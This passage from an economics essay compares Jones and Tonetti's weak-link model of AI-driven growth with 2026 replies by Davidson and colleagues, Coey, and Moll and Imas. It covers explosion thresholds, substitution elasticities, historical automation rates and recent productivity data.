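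Jones's case for business as usual is that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet did not permanently raise that rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, and AI is the next invention needed to maintain 2%. The case for acceleration is that AI could eventually automate almost all of the weak links, and growth might then exceed 5% a year. Jones gives no date for this. In the March simulations, growth exceeds 5% before 2030 if all machines improve like computers, but not within the next 50 years if past patterns continue.

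In the working paper's abstract, Jones also points out that damaging a single link can be very costly, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. AI might need only one capability to do serious harm, even though its benefits will not come until machines can do nearly everything. In his May slides, Jones argues that it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion, a third of a percent of US GDP, on AI safety.

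According to the author note, Jones had finished the essay and it was in proofs when Anthropic contacted him about the job he started on 30 June. *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), confirms his leave and names his new employer as The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. It also announces that he will co-lead a group advising the US central bank on how AI and other technologies affect productivity and jobs. The January, March and May forecasts came before he started at Anthropic, and the November working paper came after.

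## Replies in 2026 and what they dispute

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, research is a single activity, and AI speeds it up only as much as it speeds up the rest of the economy. In their May 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model AI research separately and find that growth could explode within years. They cite Jones and Tonetti only in passing, and Davidson does not seem to have published a direct reply. Jones and Tonetti list a 2025 version of this work among papers that "highlight theoretical possibilities" rather than measure automation.

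The two models turn out to disagree less about weak links than about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

### How AI research could feed on itself

The size of the AI workforce depends on the number of chips, the quality of the chips and the quality of the software. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish software research, hardware research and general research, which raises productivity in the whole economy. Growth explodes if

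f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the fraction of human tasks that AI has taken over in goods production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A). Each β is the percentage by which research effort must grow to improve the technology by 1%, so a higher β means new ideas are harder to find. The term 1−α is the labor share.

The left side adds up the further growth in the AI workforce that a 1% increase causes. Effort in software research rises by f_S percent, which improves software by f_S/β_S percent and enlarges the AI workforce by the same percentage. Hardware research works the same way. In goods production, output rises by f_Y percent, which funds f_Y percent more chips. General research also raises output, and dividing by the labor share accounts for the extra machines bought with the higher output. If the total exceeds 1%, each round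 of growth causes a larger one.

With β at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, and a labor share of 65%, the terms are:

| Channel | 13.4% of tasks automated everywhere | All software research, 5% of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.07 | 0.02 |
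| Total | 1.00 | 1.32 |

So automating a little over 13% of tasks everywhere is enough. The second column corresponds to a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which output becomes infinite within six years. Fully automating software research would only just reach the threshold by itself, and the 5% elsewhere pushes the total over it.

Hardware makes up two-thirds of the first total. A β of 0.2 means research effort growing by 7% a year improves chips by 35% a year, the pace of Moore's law. If AI took over no tasks in hardware research, it would have to take over about 40% of the tasks everywhere else. The 13% figure therefore depends on chips staying as easy to improve as they have been. General research contributes very little, and its β is close to the 3 that Jones and Tonetti use for all research.

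### What weak links do to the explosion

These results assume that σ is 1, which means that a task keeps the same share of total costs however abundant it becomes, so adding AI workers keeps raising output. When σ is below 1, that share shrinks as the task becomes more abundant, and so does the return on adding more AI. For example, if AI did unlimited amounts of the tasks that earn 13% of all income, output would be infinite at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.3 Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a one-time increase of 6%.

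The history of the labor share is evidence against σ = 1. According to ChatGPT's labels, machines took over about 72% of the tasks that people still did in 1950. If those tasks were typical and each had kept its share of costs, labor's share of income would have fallen from 65% to about 18%, but it was 58% in 2023. Even if the true automation rate was half as high, the labor share should have fallen to about 35%. New kinds of work might explain part of the gap, but the gap is large, and weak links account for it easily.

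Davidson and colleagues do consider bottlenecks. They find that the explosion survives them if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The weak-link formula gives a rough idea of the speed needed. Once machines do their tasks in great abundance, output per person grows at about x/(1−σ), where x is again the automation rate. Sustaining a growth rate g therefore takes an automation rate of g × (1−σ):

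| Growth in output per person | Automation rate needed at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 7% | 5% |
| 30% a year | 21% | 15% |

Jones and Tonetti measure automation rates of 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in computer manufacturing. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% would require automation about twelve times as fast as in private business, or about five times as fast as in computer manufacturing. The required rate is somewhat lower if general research also makes people better at the tasks they keep.

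A constant automation rate, however high, produces only constant growth. For growth to explode, the rate has to keep rising until people have no essential tasks left, either in producing goods or in general research. If that happened at an even pace over six years, machines would take over 17% of today's human tasks each year, ten times the historical rate in private business. Over a century, 1% of today's tasks a year would be enough.

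AI does all the software research in the simulation, but that research still depends on computing power to run experiments. If better ideas can't make up for scarce chips, then chips become the weak link, and people still do 95% of the tasks in hardware research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that estimates of how well research labor and computing power replace each other range from not at all to easily. For the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, it uses a range of 0 to 0.83, with a baseline of 0.61. On this evidence, it is hard to say whether automated software research would speed up or stall.

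*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects innovation, contrasts Davidson and colleagues' result with Jones and Tonetti's, but the two are compatible. With σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth if machines take over the last tasks, and Davidson and colleagues' result also depends on automation being quick. They differ in how they treat the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti derive it from 73 years of history, while Davidson and colleagues ask what happens if AI research departs from that history.

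### Objections to the model's assumptions

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) replies to the January draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper. He considers their model a very reasonable way to measure past automation, but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect fast growth, because little in it is specific to AI.

One of his objections is that, in the model, new ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task, so the tasks that are hardest to automate always stay equally far behind. In reality, a task that slows the whole economy becomes very expensive, and whoever automates it can make a fortune. Researchers would therefore concentrate on the bottlenecks.

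Jones and Tonetti's best answer is that this incentive has always existed. Firms had good reasons to automate expensive work throughout the period studied, and Jones and Tonetti even assume in their accounting that machines took over the tasks with above-average labor costs. The measured automation rate already includes the results of that effort. In private business, it has stayed near 2% a year since 1950 and slowed slightly after 2000. This answer works well for the next few decades if AI resembles earlier technologies, but less well near the end of automation, when a handful of human tasks might account for most of the economy's spending and the incentive would be much stronger than at any time in the data.

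Coey also objects that the model can't represent AI improving itself. In the flywheel, an advance in AI speeds up further research only after passing through the whole economy, where every weak link limits its effect. He has in mind a shortcut like Davidson and colleagues' software sector.

The paper answers this only in part. Its computer calibration does produce an explosion, but the feedback still runs through total output. The calibration shows what would happen if all machines improved like computers, and leaves open whether AI research could make them do so.

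Coey suggests that AI could change the idea production function itself by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. In the March calibration, raising λ from 1 to 1.06 is enough to bring the feedback strength Φ from 0.95 to just above 1, and raising φ from −2 to −1 brings it to about 1.4. In the latter case, however, the explosion would still be nearly 120 years away by Jones and Tonetti's rough formula. So Coey is right that modest changes would overturn the long-run result, but they would not bring rapid growth soon.

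His other two proposals are easier to fit into the existing model. He would add digital workers as a third input beside machines and people, and society could produce them through investment. Jones and Tonetti's framework treats a new way of doing a task as higher productivity in that task, so a digital worker is equivalent to a very good machine. Adding digital workers changes the results only if they improve or spread faster than machines have so far.

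Coey also suggests that people and AI might do bottleneck tasks together, with AI making the person more productive. Jones and Tonetti can handle this by dividing the work more finely. If a doctor uses AI to read scans and then talks to the patient, they can count reading scans as a machine task and talking as a human one. Their instructions to ChatGPT ask for this kind of division when a task is partly automated. This approach doesn't work if the AI makes the doctor better at talking to the patient. People's own task productivity would then grow faster than the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assume.

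### If the last tasks go together

General-purpose AI might break the historical pattern in a more basic way. A combine harvester can't weld, so engineers had to start nearly from scratch for each new kind of work, and they left the tasks least suited to machines until last. An AI system that can learn almost any task, combined with sufficiently dexterous robots, might automate most of the remaining tasks within a few years of each other. Once people have no essential tasks, the value of σ between human and machine tasks no longer matters.

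Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case covers this possibility, and growth explodes in it. But the simulation still automates tasks gradually in a fixed order, with the spacing between tasks fitted to data from 1950 to 2023. The late date of the explosion is therefore not evidence against a technology that would automate the last tasks all at once.

One argument for the historical approach is that electricity and computers were also general-purpose technologies, and neither shows up as a jump in the automation rate for private business. Computers can run any program, yet each new use needed people to write the software, reorganize the work and often build special equipment. AI greatly reduces the work of writing software. It is less clear how much it reduces the other two, and this probably differs between, say, bookkeeping and rewiring an old building. The data do contain some signs of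 change, since automation in the software industry speeds up substantially over time according to ChatGPT's labels.

Removing people from production would still leave other weak links. Energy, land and raw materials can limit output just as labor does, and machines can't make unlimited amounts of them. These limits may be much looser than the human ones, but σ should still matter for them, even if it no longer matters for labor.

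### Does σ stay the same when changes are very large?

Everything so far treats σ as a constant. Economists mostly estimate such elasticities from modest changes in wages and prices, but forecasting AI's effects may require knowing what happens when some kinds of work become a thousand times more abundant.

Suppose an online lesson costs $100, of which $99 is teaching and $1 is running the servers. As AI makes the teaching cheaper, the total cost at first falls almost in proportion. Students switch from classrooms to online lessons in large numbers, and online teaching looks like an excellent substitute for everything else. But even if teaching becomes free, the lesson still costs $1, and the servers are then the weak link that keeps the cost from falling further. An economist who observed only the first stage would see no sign of this bottleneck.

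The error can also go the other way, with data from ordinary times making a task look more essential than it is. When a task becomes extremely expensive relative to everything else, firms may redesign the product to avoid needing it. A builder who can't find electricians for old houses, for example, may replace the houses with factory-made ones. Small price changes would not justify such a redesign, so data from ordinary times would not show that it was possible.

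Jones and Tonetti's evidence on computers' shrinking share of income comes from a very large change, which makes it better than a study of small price changes. But it fits a σ of 0.3 only if computers also kept spreading to new tasks. If computing power per unit of output grew a hundredfold after 2000, then with a fixed set of tasks and a σ of 0.3, computers' share of income would have fallen by a factor of more than 40,000. It actually fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, which on its own would suggest a σ of about 0.93.

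There is no contradiction in the model, because weak links push the share down and automation pushes it back up. But the strength of each force can't be estimated from the same data without a separate measure of automation, so the argument about σ again depends on ChatGPT's labels.

### Economists who expect 4–5% growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline for that period, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

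They recommend thinking about how rich the country will be before its growth rate. Doubling an economy in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and increasing it tenfold takes 16.6%. Many people who would accept a forecast of 15% annual growth might hesitate to predict that incomes will be eight times as high by 2041. The exercise is a useful check on intuition, but it is not evidence about what AI can do.

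Their economic argument is that rapid growth needs several things at once:

- automation has to be fast and cover the whole economy;
- people have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce;
- someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to make it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value;
- AI has to automate research and make technology itself grow explosively.

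The second condition is close to the weak-link argument. If people spend their extra income on personal care, or on scarce things such as land, the automated part of the economy becomes less important. Davidson and colleagues differ most from Jones and Tonetti on the first and last conditions. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth, and say that a textbook model can produce it with ordinary-looking numbers.

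Their baseline is far above Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast. Growth of 4–5% for 15 years would raise income by 80% to 108%, compared with about 35% at the usual 2%. In the March simulation that continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, while in the one based on computers it is close to 10% after 20 years. So even economists who reject explosive growth may expect considerably more from AI than past patterns imply.

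Moll and Imas have also bet that growth in US income per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet tests the most extreme predictions, so they would still win if growth reached 12%, even though that would contradict their view of the next decade.

### The evidence so far

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that the length of tasks AI completes with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months, and it attributes a little under half of that growth to better software.

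Productivity growth was still far below that pace at the end of 2025. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for how intensively workers and machines are used grew only 0.2% over the year. Frey expects productivity growth from AI to fall short even of the late 1990s, when output per hour grew about 3% a year.

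Weak productivity growth fits the weak-link model, but it fits the other models almost as well. In Jones and Tonetti's slower March simulation, growth should have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points between 2020 and 2026. That is too small to detect with the two measures Frey cites, which differ by 1.6 points, partly because they cover different periods. Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts when software research is fully automated, and their model gives no reason to expect unusual growth in the whole economy before then. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise expected most of the acceleration to come near the end.

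In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, the gains from automation come only as machines improve after they take over a task, so a sudden wave of automation in 2026 might barely show up in that year's productivity figures.

The automation rate would be more informative. If machines took over 7% or more of people's remaining tasks a year across the economy for several years in a row, the historical pattern would clearly have broken. If the rate stayed near 2% while AI kept improving, that would be strong evidence for Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast. But their estimates for private business end in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared.
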